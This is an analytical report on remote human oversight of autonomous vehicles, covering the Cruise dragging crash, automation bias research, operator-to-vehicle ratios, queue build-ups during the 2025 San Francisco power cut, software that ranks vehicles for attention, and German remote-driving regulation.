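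It is much less clear what the staff understood. According to notes that Quinn Emanuel cites, they saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and heard bumps while the car was pulling over. Koopman concludes that they seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately. But a person can hear bumps without understanding that somebody is trapped, and the staff described the event as a "minor collision". Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team gave it a low severity rating based on that description. The rest of the company did not get a clear account of the dragging until 3:45 the next morning.

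*In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup* (Mathews, 2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote staff saw. Cruise interviewed two operators about a week after the crash but had laid them off by the time Quinn Emanuel wanted to speak to them, so the firm had to rely on a colleague's notes. One agent who was on duty that night told Mathews that nobody from Cruise had ever asked about it. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors, which is a reason to read the firm's account with some caution.

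The clips may have affected what people understood. The first one showed the Nissan hitting a pedestrian and the Cruise car failing to avoid her, but not what the Cruise car did next. A wide-angle camera on the left side of the Cruise car had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The published accounts do not establish whether any operator had that camera open.

Koopman recommends that after a collision a car wait briefly for remote assistance, and not move until it has established where everyone is, including anyone underneath. This would sometimes leave a damaged car in a lane with moving traffic, which has its own risks, but an operator can only help if the car stays still long enough for them to look.

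According to Waymo's letter, alerts asking operators to confirm a collision should reach them in about 100 milliseconds, but the software "is designed to pull over with or without this confirmation". Waymo does not explain in the letter how a car would make sure no one is underneath it before moving. If it cannot do so reliably, the fast alert would not prevent another accident like the one in San Francisco.

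### When two checks share the same evidence

Companies often present the software and the operator as two layers of protection. How much the second layer adds depends on whether the two make their mistakes in the same situations. The chance that both are wrong is:

both wrong = machine's error rate × operator's error rate when the machine is wrong

Suppose that the machine is wrong 1% of the time and the operator 2% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 20 of every 100,000 cases. If the operator is instead wrong in 30% of the cases that the machine gets wrong, both will be wrong in 300 of every 100,000, or 15 times as many. These numbers are illustrative, since no company has published real ones.

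A company that audits only how often operators are correct might not notice the difference between the two examples. The operator in the second example can still have an overall error rate of 2%, the same as in the first, if they are wrong in about 1.7% of the cases that the software gets right. To detect the problem, the company has to look separately at the cases that the software gets wrong.

The operator's errors and the software's are likely to coincide. Both rely on the same cameras, so low sun that washes out a bus's lights affects both. The operator may also see a drawn scene that repeats the software's mistakes. And because the software requests help mainly with ambiguous scenes, it is likely to be wrong in far more than 1% of those cases. If it would be wrong in 20% of them, and the operator would also be wrong in 30% of that 20%, both would be wrong in 6% of all requests.

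Even this calculation assumes that the car goes wrong only when the software and the operator are both wrong. That is true if either of them can keep the car stationary. If the software adopts the operator's answer, the operator's error alone is enough, and there is only one layer of protection. The Austin case looks more like this, because the car had stopped correctly and moved off after the operator answered.

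The best second check would use evidence that does not come from the car's cameras. Koopman mentions apps that track school buses online, which could help a robotaxi avoid them. School Bus Fleet describes a product from HAAS Alert that lets buses warn approaching drivers. A radio message from the bus does not depend on the light or a clear view. No message would arrive if the bus lacked the equipment or the equipment broke, so a car should not treat the lack of a warning as permission to pass.

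### Experiments on automation bias

An operator and a machine can make the same error because they share a camera, but also because people give a machine's output too much weight when they have better evidence in front of them. Researchers call this tendency automation bias. It can lead people to overlook something because the machine did not flag it, or to do something wrong because the machine recommended it.

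In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a simple flight simulation to test how 80 students responded when a computer aid missed a problem or gave wrong advice. Half the students had an aid that told them when a gauge needed attention, and the other half had only the gauges. The researchers told everyone that the gauges were completely reliable. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the test events, whereas those with it did so only 59% of the time when it failed to alert them. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

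False alerts can mislead even trained people. In a 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues gave airline pilots a false engine-fire warning in a simulator while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. All the pilots who received the warning shut the engine down, and about two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had never appeared. The warning had apparently changed what they remembered seeing, which is worrying for any company that relies on an operator's memory to investigate a crash.

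More recent experiments use AI:

- **Mammograms.** In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, about 80% of the ratings were correct at every level of experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right only 20% of the time, and the most experienced 46%.
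- **Medical diagnosis.** In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors written cases and advice from a language model. All the doctors had completed training in how to use AI. Those who received sound advice scored about 85%, compared with 73% for those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases.
- **Identifying aircraft.** In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft in pictures, and then let them change their answers after a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to rely on it too much. Those with almost none were slightly distrustful.

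None of these participants was operating a vehicle. The closest evidence comes from Bogg and Birrell's monitoring experiment, in which people almost always agreed with the vehicle's assessment of whether it needed help. That assessment was usually right, so agreeing was often sensible.

Automation bias is hard to judge outside a laboratory. An operator who follows a machine that is right 99% of the time will make few mistakes overall, and checking everything from scratch would take so long that the machine would save no time. But following the machine does harm in the remaining 1% of cases, which are the ones where the company most needs a person.

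Automation bias should be strongest when the software shows a proposed answer. An operator who approves a plan with one click, as at May Mobility or Motional, is in a similar position to the radiologists. A Waymo operator who receives an open question has less of a suggestion to accept. Based on what the NTSB has published so far, the Austin error therefore does not fit the usual pattern.

### Human labels in Uruzgan and Kabul

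A label from another person can have the same effect. In 2006 Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier. The examiners did not recognise the prints. A colleague told each examiner that the pair came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly matched a print to an innocent man. Three examiners then said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and only one still called them a match. The sample was tiny, but four of the five experts departed from their own earlier judgement of the same prints.

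Two American drone operations show the possible consequences. In both, people watched the video for hours, and official inquiries later reconstructed how they had interpreted it.

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada began following three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, near a village where American special forces were operating. Intercepted radio messages suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering, so the crew looked for weapons and other signs of an attack on the soldiers. They reported the adults they saw as "military-aged males". That phrase describes only sex and approximate age, but it made the passengers sound like fighters.

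Image analysts in Florida watched the same video and sent the crew typed messages. When the analysts reported at least one child, some crew members doubted it aloud. As the description passed between people, "children" became "adolescents", and someone remarked that a teenager with a weapon was just as dangerous. The ground commander, who relied on the crew's reports, approved a strike. Helicopters fired on the vehicles, which by then were moving away from the soldiers. The passengers were civilians, and the US Army's inquiry found that the strike had killed up to 23 of them.

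Major General Timothy McHale, who led the inquiry, blamed inaccurate and unprofessional reporting by the Predator crew. He found that the crew had ignored or played down information that the convoy was not hostile, and he criticised the command posts for not questioning the reports. The analysts had noticed a child, but their observation did not prevent the strike because it had to pass through the crew, who already had a different interpretation.

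On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber attacked Kabul airport, American forces followed a white Toyota Corolla through the city for about eight hours. They had intelligence that the next attacker might use such a car. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. He made several stops during an ordinary day, and he and his colleagues loaded containers into the car. The containers apparently held water, but the people watching took them for explosives. A drone fired a missile at the car in the courtyard of his home, killing Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

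Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the mistake to errors in carrying out the operation, combined with poor communication and confirmation bias, which is the tendency to notice and believe evidence that fits what one already thinks. In Said's example, a man with a computer bag looked suspicious because the airport bomber had carried explosives in a similar one. The video also showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, but Said stressed that the child was easy to miss in real time.

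Both strikes are easier to judge now that their outcomes are known. The crews had reason to fear an attack, and a harmless explanation is not always the right one. Still, the two cases suggest that more time to watch may not be enough to correct a bad label. Over eight hours, an ordinary driver does many things that could look like preparations for an attack, and someone who expects an attack takes each one as further evidence. A robotaxi operator has far less time and far less reason to suspect anyone, but a label such as "side impact" can shape how the operator interprets a crash in the same way, on a smaller scale.

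### Neutral questions, second readers and "unsure"

Police line-ups provide some of the best evidence for asking neutral questions. In 1981 Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine staged an act of vandalism in front of students and then asked them to pick the culprit out of a line-up. When the culprit was not in the line-up, 78% of the students identified an innocent man if the instructions implied that the culprit was there. That fell to 33% if the instructions said that the culprit might not be there and offered the option of choosing nobody.

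In Austin, a more neutral version would have been "What are the red lights and stop arms on the marked vehicle doing?", with possible answers of "lights flashing or arm out", "lights off and arm in" and "cannot tell". This avoids the ambiguous "No" and makes the operator look for something specific. However, it takes slightly longer to answer, and designers have to think of the right options in advance. Even a neutral question also suggests that something is wrong, because the operator is being asked at all.

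Showing raw video beside the labels is necessary but probably not enough. The students in Skitka and colleagues' experiment had accurate gauges and still followed bad advice most of the time. Making people form their own opinion seems to help more. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that made people think before accepting an AI system's suggestion, such as one that asked for their own answer first. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs, but disliked the ones that worked best.

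An operator could therefore see the plain video first, answer, and only then see the boxes and the software's proposal. But this order may also make people less willing to accept good advice. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays, and those who recorded a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. The extra few seconds matter little when the car is stopped, so this order suits questions where a wrong answer could hurt somebody. The video should also run from before the request up to the present and, after a collision, include every camera near the point of contact.

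A second operator helps only if they work separately from the first. In 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews sharing an automated aid made about as many errors as individuals. The analysts who spotted a child in Uruzgan faced a related problem, because the crew could dismiss their observation. The second operator should therefore answer without seeing the first operator's answer or the software's guess, and send that answer directly to the vehicle.

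Suppose that operators wrongly answer "No" 5% of the time when a bus's signals are on. If two operators' errors were independent, both would be wrong only 0.25% of the time. If the second operator is wrong in 30% of the cases that the first gets wrong, both would be wrong 1.5% of the time, which is still well below 5%. To save staff time, the software could accept a single "Yes", which keeps the car stationary, and request a second operator's answer only after a "No".

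After the Kabul strike, Said recommended assigning a person or group to challenge the team's interpretation. This could help in a long military operation, but there is less evidence for it than for separate readings, and someone whose job is always to object may be easy to ignore.

The answers on the operator's screen should include "unsure", because people often do not volunteer it. When Nathan Weber and Timothy Perfect tested eyewitnesses in 2012, hardly any said "don't know" unprompted. When the researchers offered it as an option, many more chose it, and the remaining identifications were more accurate. If a robotaxi operator selects "unsure", the system should provide help, such as another camera view or a second operator, while the car stays where it is.

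Operators will choose "unsure" only if it does not count against them. Waymo wrote that it measures its operators by correctness and handling time, and that an operator who makes a mistake is immediately decertified until they complete remedial training. Measuring correctness discourages careless answers, but measuring handling time could discourage operators from taking a longer look. If an "unsure" sends the question to a colleague, it should count as correct whenever the picture really was unclear, which managers can check by reviewing the video. Managers should also watch for operators who choose "unsure" too readily, because a fleet of overly cautious cars can block many streets.

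Because dangerous cases are rare, companies can also add known ones to operators' work. Airport security systems regularly insert false images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, which keeps staff alert and shows how many they miss. Waymo already trains operators with recordings of real events. It could mix recordings into their live work, including some where the software's label was wrong or a bus's signals were hard to see, as long as the answers did not go to a real car. This would also measure how often operators are wrong when the software is wrong, which determines how much protection they add.

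## One operator for many vehicles

Second opinions and careful answers take up operators' time, but companies want each operator to serve as many vehicles as possible. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of vehicles that one operator can serve at once. If a company assigns an operator too many vehicles, some can be left waiting for an answer even when the operator is skilled and has a sharp picture.

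### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed the measure in 2003. It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long an operator needs to get it working properly again, which includes finding out what is wrong. The usual formula is:

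fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a robotaxi drives for 20 minutes between requests and an operator deals with each request in 30 seconds. Neglect time is 40 times as long as interaction time, so the fan-out is 41. The operator helps one car while the other 40 drive themselves. A remote driver can't look away from the road for more than a moment, so their neglect time is close to zero and their fan-out is 1.

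A company can raise fan-out with software that needs help less often or an interface that lets operators help more quickly. But a longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator can ignore a slower robot for longer because it takes longer to reach its next obstacle, even though it gets less done. Neglect time also depends on the operator, because people who do not trust a robot step in sooner.

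*FleetScape* (2026), a study of an interface for supervising drones, reports that each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds in pilot tests. Sending a recharged drone back up took the operator about 5 seconds, flying one by hand took 38, and replanning a route took 51. Half of the interactions were take-offs, so the average interaction took between 22 and 28 seconds. This gives a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12 drones per operator.

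### Waiting and regaining awareness

The formula works only if the vehicles are alike and independent of each other, requests never overlap, and the operator always moves straight to the vehicle that needs help. With 41 robotaxis in the example above, the operator would be busy every second of the shift. If two requests overlapped, one car would have to wait, and the operator would have no spare time to catch up.

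Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. That would limit the operator to 28 cars. Cummings and Mitchell also add waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. If the robotaxis wait 30 seconds on average, fan-out falls from 41 to 21.

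The operator also needs time to regain awareness after switching vehicles, which Cummings and Mitchell count as part of interaction time. They could not measure it separately because their software recorded when a person turned to a vehicle but not when that person understood its situation. Leaving this time out makes fan-out look too high. If an operator needs 20 seconds to regain awareness and 30 seconds to answer each robotaxi request, fan-out is 25 even without any waiting.

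Cummings and Mitchell tested their correction with 12 people, most of them from the military or officer training. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences and had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Waits caused by operators not noticing a problem averaged 264 seconds, and waits in a queue averaged 35. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. One version of the software warned of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, but people focused so much on perfecting the schedule that they neglected drones that needed attention.

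Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The balance between the two kinds of waiting would also differ in a robotaxi service. Waymo's cars send a request when they need help, so the queue should matter more than whether an operator notices a problem. Noticing matters most in remote monitoring and when a car does not detect its own problem, as in the Cruise crash.

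### Staffing ratios and request rates

In February 2026, Waymo had roughly 70 operators on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles each. This ratio is only a rough guide to their workload, because the 70 include a team that handles collisions and talks to emergency services, and some of the 3,000 cars are always charging or parked.

Press reports in 2024 described operators at Baidu's robotaxi service in Wuhan, China, who each looked after three cars. Pony.ai, another Chinese robotaxi company, told investors in 2025 that it aimed to have one remote assistant for every 30 cars by the end of that year.

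A ratio of vehicles to operators means little without the request rate, which all seven companies withheld from Senator Markey. If each request takes 15 seconds and 43 cars each send one an hour, their operator is busy for about 11 minutes of that hour. At six requests per car, the operator has almost 65 minutes of work each hour, and the queue keeps growing.

Waymo's other figures give a rough upper limit on how often its cars need help. The cars drive over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles per hour of each operator's shift. An operator who took 15 seconds per request and was busy 70% of the time could answer 168 requests an hour, or one for every two miles driven. The staffing would therefore be sufficient if the cars needed help every two miles, but Waymo could also have this many operators if the cars needed help every 200 miles and it kept plenty of operators in reserve.

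Cruise was more open about this. In November 2023, its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that remote staff were assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time, with one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. The basic formula for fan-out is 1 divided by the share of time a vehicle needs the operator, which gives 25 to 50 cars per assistant for Cruise. The company employed considerably more assistants than that minimum, which makes sense if it wanted short waits and spare staff for busy periods.

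### How a queue builds up

Even generous staffing can be inadequate if many cars request help at once. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 operators each take 15 seconds per request, so together they can handle 80 a minute. If 40 requests arrive each minute on a normal evening, the operators are busy half the time.

Then a citywide disruption raises requests to 120 a minute. The operators still clear 80, so the queue grows by 40 every minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach an operator. If requests then fall back to 40 a minute, the operators need another ten minutes to clear the backlog.

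The wait depends heavily on how long each answer takes. If unfamiliar scenes raise the time from 15 to 20 seconds, the operators can answer only 60 requests a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request waits ten minutes instead of five. The queue itself may also add requests, because waiting cars block the road and the cars behind them send requests of their own.

Operators who serve several cities can absorb a surge of requests in one city if demand in the others stays low. If requests surge in several cities at once, the company can't train more operators in time, so it has to reduce the number of requests, either by taking cars off the road or by letting them handle more situations without help.

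### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Fortune reports that a substation fire had cut off 130,000 homes and businesses. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes sends an operator a request to confirm that it may go, and waits at the junction until it gets an answer.

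Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), draws on emergency call and dispatch records.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12 p.m. | Some signals go dark, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew to reach the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic |
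| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities are losing power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests rise well above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the return of its cars |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about robotaxis |

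Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They stopped 1,593 times, or about twice per car, for at least two minutes when they could not proceed without outside help. Waymo cautions that some of these stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or emergency crews had to move the car in the remaining cases, which the city puts at up to 64.

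The city counted 42 incidents involving robotaxis, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and considers this an undercount because its staff were busy. Its emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said the surge in requests had also slowed the hotline, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. A shared bottleneck like this is especially harmful because fire crews use the hotline to tell the company which car to move first.

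Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* attributes the delays to a "concentrated spike" in requests that created a backlog. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) offers another possible explanation, that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks and left cars unable to contact their operators. Lost links may have added to the problem, but a surge of requests could only have reached Waymo if many cars were still connected.

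The published figures do not fully explain that backlog. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every crossing had required an operator and all had happened within three hours, operators would have received about 39 requests a minute. Seventy operators, the number on duty two months later, could have kept up if each request took less than about 1 minute 48 seconds. So either far fewer operators were available, or each answer took minutes, or cars sent many requests about other things, such as the traffic jams.

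Poor handling of the queue might also have made the delays worse than the shortage of operators alone would have. Smith suggests this in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, though he labels it as speculation. He says he has seen robotaxi companies with inadequate systems for ranking and assigning requests when there are too many. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Operators have to free these cars in the right order, which is hard if the system treats each request separately.

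Smith also questions whether a car that waits in a traffic lane for an answer meets the standard for Level 4, at which it should reach a minimal risk condition by itself. He argues that Level 3 may be the better description if the car pauses where a human driver would not. The power cut supports his point, because slow answers were supposed only to delay the cars, but they also held up an ambulance.

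Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. The timing supports him, since reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended rides, when empty cars still had to park or drive back through dark junctions. Stopping at 5 p.m., when requests surged, would have given Waymo almost an hour more to clear the streets. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Mary Cummings called for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure.

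Waymo has since made two main changes. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that they can act sooner. Staff can also mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

The second change probably does more to prevent a backlog, but it also means that people check fewer crossings. Whether that matters depends on how often operators had told a car not to go, which Waymo does not mention in either account. If they rarely did, the checks added little safety and caused much of the delay, but if they often did, the cars now need another way to avoid the mistakes that operators were catching.

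### Other stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped all over Wuhan. Gioino (2026) reports in Fortune that more than a hundred stopped, some on elevated roads, and that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the outage began at 8:57 p.m., with minor collisions but no injuries. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

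Unlike the problem in San Francisco, this failure itself stopped the cars, but it too left many people needing help at once. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes one passenger whose car stopped on a ring road with lorries passing on both sides. He said he could not get through on the car's emergency system, and his video showed the car's screen repeatedly ending his calls. A company that plans only for requests from cars may overlook calls from passengers.

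Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday. Remote advice cannot move a car with an empty battery, so the bottleneck in such cases is the number of crews who can fetch it.

On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several cars caused traffic jams. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo had already reduced its fleet because of the forecast, and it paused service at around 11 a.m. This is closer to what Koopman recommended, and having fewer cars out presumably limited the disruption.

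Two days later, Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update because of problems with closed motorway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Police had directed traffic at some junctions during the power cut. Even with information about the power cut, a car still has to interpret an officer's signals or request help from someone who can.

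### Experiments with several vehicles

An operator may find ten vehicles easy to watch until two of them need help. In *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles* (Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues, 2023), 15 employees of the truck maker Scania each supervised ten simulated trucks driving between two freight hubs. They had to keep the trucks evenly spaced and deal with five problems, including a bathtub in the road and a puddle that the sensors could not assess. For some problems they gave the truck permission to proceed, and for others they moved to a steering wheel and drove it.

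Several participants missed alerts, even though each alert came with a sound and appeared in three places on the screen. Some were bored after an hour and a half. Several thought they could easily monitor ten trucks if nothing else was going on, but participants worried about several trucks having problems at once. They found it natural to switch between monitoring, assisting and driving, which the researchers had expected to be tiring, and said the hard part was solving the problems. The study always used ten trucks, so it cannot show how many would be too many.

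*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of cars per operator from one to four. In its simulation, 23 people guided the cars through roadworks. All the requests arrived at the same moment, and participants had two minutes to deal with them. Participants drew a path with the mouse, clicked a series of points or chose from paths that the software proposed.

Missed requests and the time cars spent waiting both increased with the number of cars. Workload rose from 5.5 out of 20 with one car to 9.5 with four. Steering accuracy declined less than waiting time and workload did, with cars about 25% further from the centre of the lane over the same stretch of road when there were four than when there was one.

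With four cars, people who drew paths missed far more requests than those who chose a proposed path, and they rated drawing as the most demanding method. Choosing from proposals seems to be a good way to let one operator handle more cars. But operators may accept bad proposals because of automation bias, so a company that adopts this method to save staff should check how often that happens.

Participants barely looked at the list of waiting requests, and one wanted the main view to switch automatically to the most urgent car. Pilot tests had shown that four simultaneous requests were already very demanding. The participants were 28 or younger and new to the work, and trained operators might manage more. But the simulation had no network delay, and all the cars were at similar roadworks. An operator who switches between a blocked street in one city and a flooded one in another has more to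 work out each time.

### Software that ranks vehicles

If operators cannot look at every vehicle, software can suggest which to check first. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each car sends a short message listing the lanes, the objects it has detected, their predicted movements and its own planned path. A language model on a central computer turns this message into a description of the scene and an urgency score. A score of 0 means the plan is safe and efficient, 5 means it is safe but inefficient, and 10 means there is immediate danger.

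The description could shorten the time an operator needs to understand a new scene. The messages are also small, at about 40 kilobytes, while uncompressed images from all the car's cameras take up 25 megabytes, or 625 times as much. Video compressed enough for a cellular connection would be only about two to four times as large as the messages.

Peng and colleagues tested the system on recorded drives. Human annotators had checked and corrected an urgency score for each sample. The researchers counted the system as wrong if its score was lower than the corrected score or more than 2 points higher. It was wrong in 12% of samples, compared with 14% to 16% for the general-purpose models they tested.

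This figure may make the system look better at finding danger than it is. About 85% of the test samples showed ordinary human driving, most of which was presumably safe. A program that gave every car a score of 2 would count as correct for every sample with a true score between 0 and 2, yet it would never identify an emergency. The overall error rate does not show how often the system gave a low score to a dangerous plan, which would be more useful to know.

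The ranking also misses hazards the car has failed to detect, and better scoring cannot fix this because the messages, like the drawn scene on an operator's screen, leave those hazards out. A plan to drive into an undetected pedestrian therefore looks safe, and the car that most needs a person could be at the bottom of the list. Without a ranking, an operator might still come across that car by chance, but the ranking would direct their attention to other cars.

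Ranking cars by their individual risk can also put them in the wrong order for the fleet. A car that has stopped safely may deserve a low risk score for its own plan, but it should come first if it is blocking an ambulance. Participants in Andersson and colleagues' study wanted help deciding which alarm to deal with first, and the researchers concluded that a ranking has to account for the whole operation. For instance, a truck that breaks down at a hub entrance soon holds up the trucks behind it.

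Ranking could be safer if the system raised a car's priority the longer it waited, for example by adding a point for every minute. A car that started at 2 would then overtake a new request with a score of 10 after just over eight minutes, so it could not stay at the bottom indefinitely. Calls from fire crews, police and passengers should be able to move a car to the top whatever its score, and separate staff who do not handle ordinary requests should answer them.

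Operators should also check a random selection of low-ranked cars on plain video, before they see the score or the description. These checks take up some of the time the ranking saves, but they give the company a chance to find out what the software misses. The company cannot learn this if operators look only at the cars the software has chosen. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested their system with operators or a live fleet, so it is unknown whether operators would notice when the ranking was wrong.

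## What the law asks of remote human oversight

Laws that put a person in charge of a machine usually aim to have that person prevent harm the machine would otherwise cause, and to make somebody answerable if harm happens anyway. A law can achieve the second aim without the first. For example, the log shows which operator approved a manoeuvre even if the picture was too blurred for the operator to prevent harm.

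### Meaningful human control and the moral crumple zone

Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in the 2010s, because they thought that having a person press a button was not enough. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it by two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
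- **Tracing.** What the system does can be traced to at least one person, in its design or its use, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for it.

Suppose compression has blurred out the courier's shoes behind the delivery van. The operator suggests a path through the gap, and the car hits the courier because its sensors missed them too. Everyone involved wanted the car to avoid people, but tracking failed because neither the operator nor the car detected the courier, so the car did not respond to that reason.

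Tracing also fails for the operator if nobody had told them how much the compression could hide. It might succeed for an engineer who chose the compression setting and knew what it removed. If the company never tested the setting, there may be no such engineer. In that case, nobody had meaningful control by this definition, even though a human approved the manoeuvre.

When an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame, although they had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the person protects the technology's reputation as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In the van example, the company could truthfully report that its software had followed a human's advice.

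In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had failed to classify her correctly, and Uber had set the factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever the software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

That driver had also been streaming a television programme on a phone. The main difficulty with Elish's idea is that a person can be a convenient target for blame and still have done something wrong. Blame also does not always fall on the operator. After Cruise's San Francisco crash, the company lost its permits and its chief executive resigned. Tesla's reports of its remotely driven crashes understate the operator's role, because they list the ADS as engaged while a person was driving.

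Critics of meaningful human control object that "responding to reasons" is hard to measure and that people's reasons conflict. For example, a passenger wants to get to the airport, while a pedestrian wants the car to wait. The tracing condition may also be too easy to meet, because a well-informed designer can satisfy it even if the operator on duty understands nothing. For remote operation, the two conditions are more useful as questions for an investigator than as a pass-or-fail test. The investigator would need to know what was on the operator's screen, which Cruise's own investigation could not establish.

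### Germany's remote driving regulation

The German transport ministry's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025) regulates remote driving. It took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030. It covers cars, vans, buses and trucks steered by a person outside the vehicle, who is legally the driver. The vehicle and the area where it will drive each need separate approval.

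Most of the losses described in earlier sections have a matching rule.

| What the operator may lose | What the regulation requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Width of view | 210 degrees across and 40 degrees high to the front, for cars and light vans | Pixels per degree and frames per second |
| Up-to-date picture | At most 0.2 seconds for the picture and the command together, or a lower speed | How fast the vehicle responds to the command |
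| Sound | Spatial sound from around the vehicle, which the operator cannot switch off | The range of frequencies |
| Touch | Controls that help the operator feel brake pressure and steering resistance | Acceleration and vibration |
| Attention | Continuous checks that the operator is present and attentive | Whether they understand the scene |

The latency limit applies to the sum of two delays, from the camera to the operator's screen and from the operator's controls to the vehicle's actuators, the parts that move the steering and brakes. It excludes the time the actuators take to respond. The Luxembourg research car had a full loop of 499 milliseconds, but only about 230 would count, because its steering accounted for the other 270. Both figures exceed the limit, but the operator would experience the full 499 milliseconds.

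A vehicle that exceeds the limit may keep driving more slowly. The station calculates a new maximum speed at which the vehicle travels no further during the longer delay than it did during 0.2 seconds:

new speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ measured delay in seconds

With a delay of 0.25 seconds, a car at 50 km/h has to slow to 40 km/h. If the delay is still 0.25 seconds at that speed, the station recalculates from 40, giving 32 and then about 26. A persistent delay therefore reduces the vehicle to a very low speed. This rule is better than a fixed cut-off, which could force a vehicle to stop in traffic because of a brief delay. But the station only displays the new speed, and the operator has to slow the vehicle.

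The station must also show the measured delay, the vehicle's predicted path and its stopping distance, including the distance travelled during the delay. Graf's corridor is a strip on the road that shows much the same information.

The regulation is weakest on image detail. The German text requires the picture to let the operator clearly classify moving and stationary objects "at an appropriate distance", even in darkness and poor visibility. The goal is right, but the regulation doesn't specify a distance or a test.

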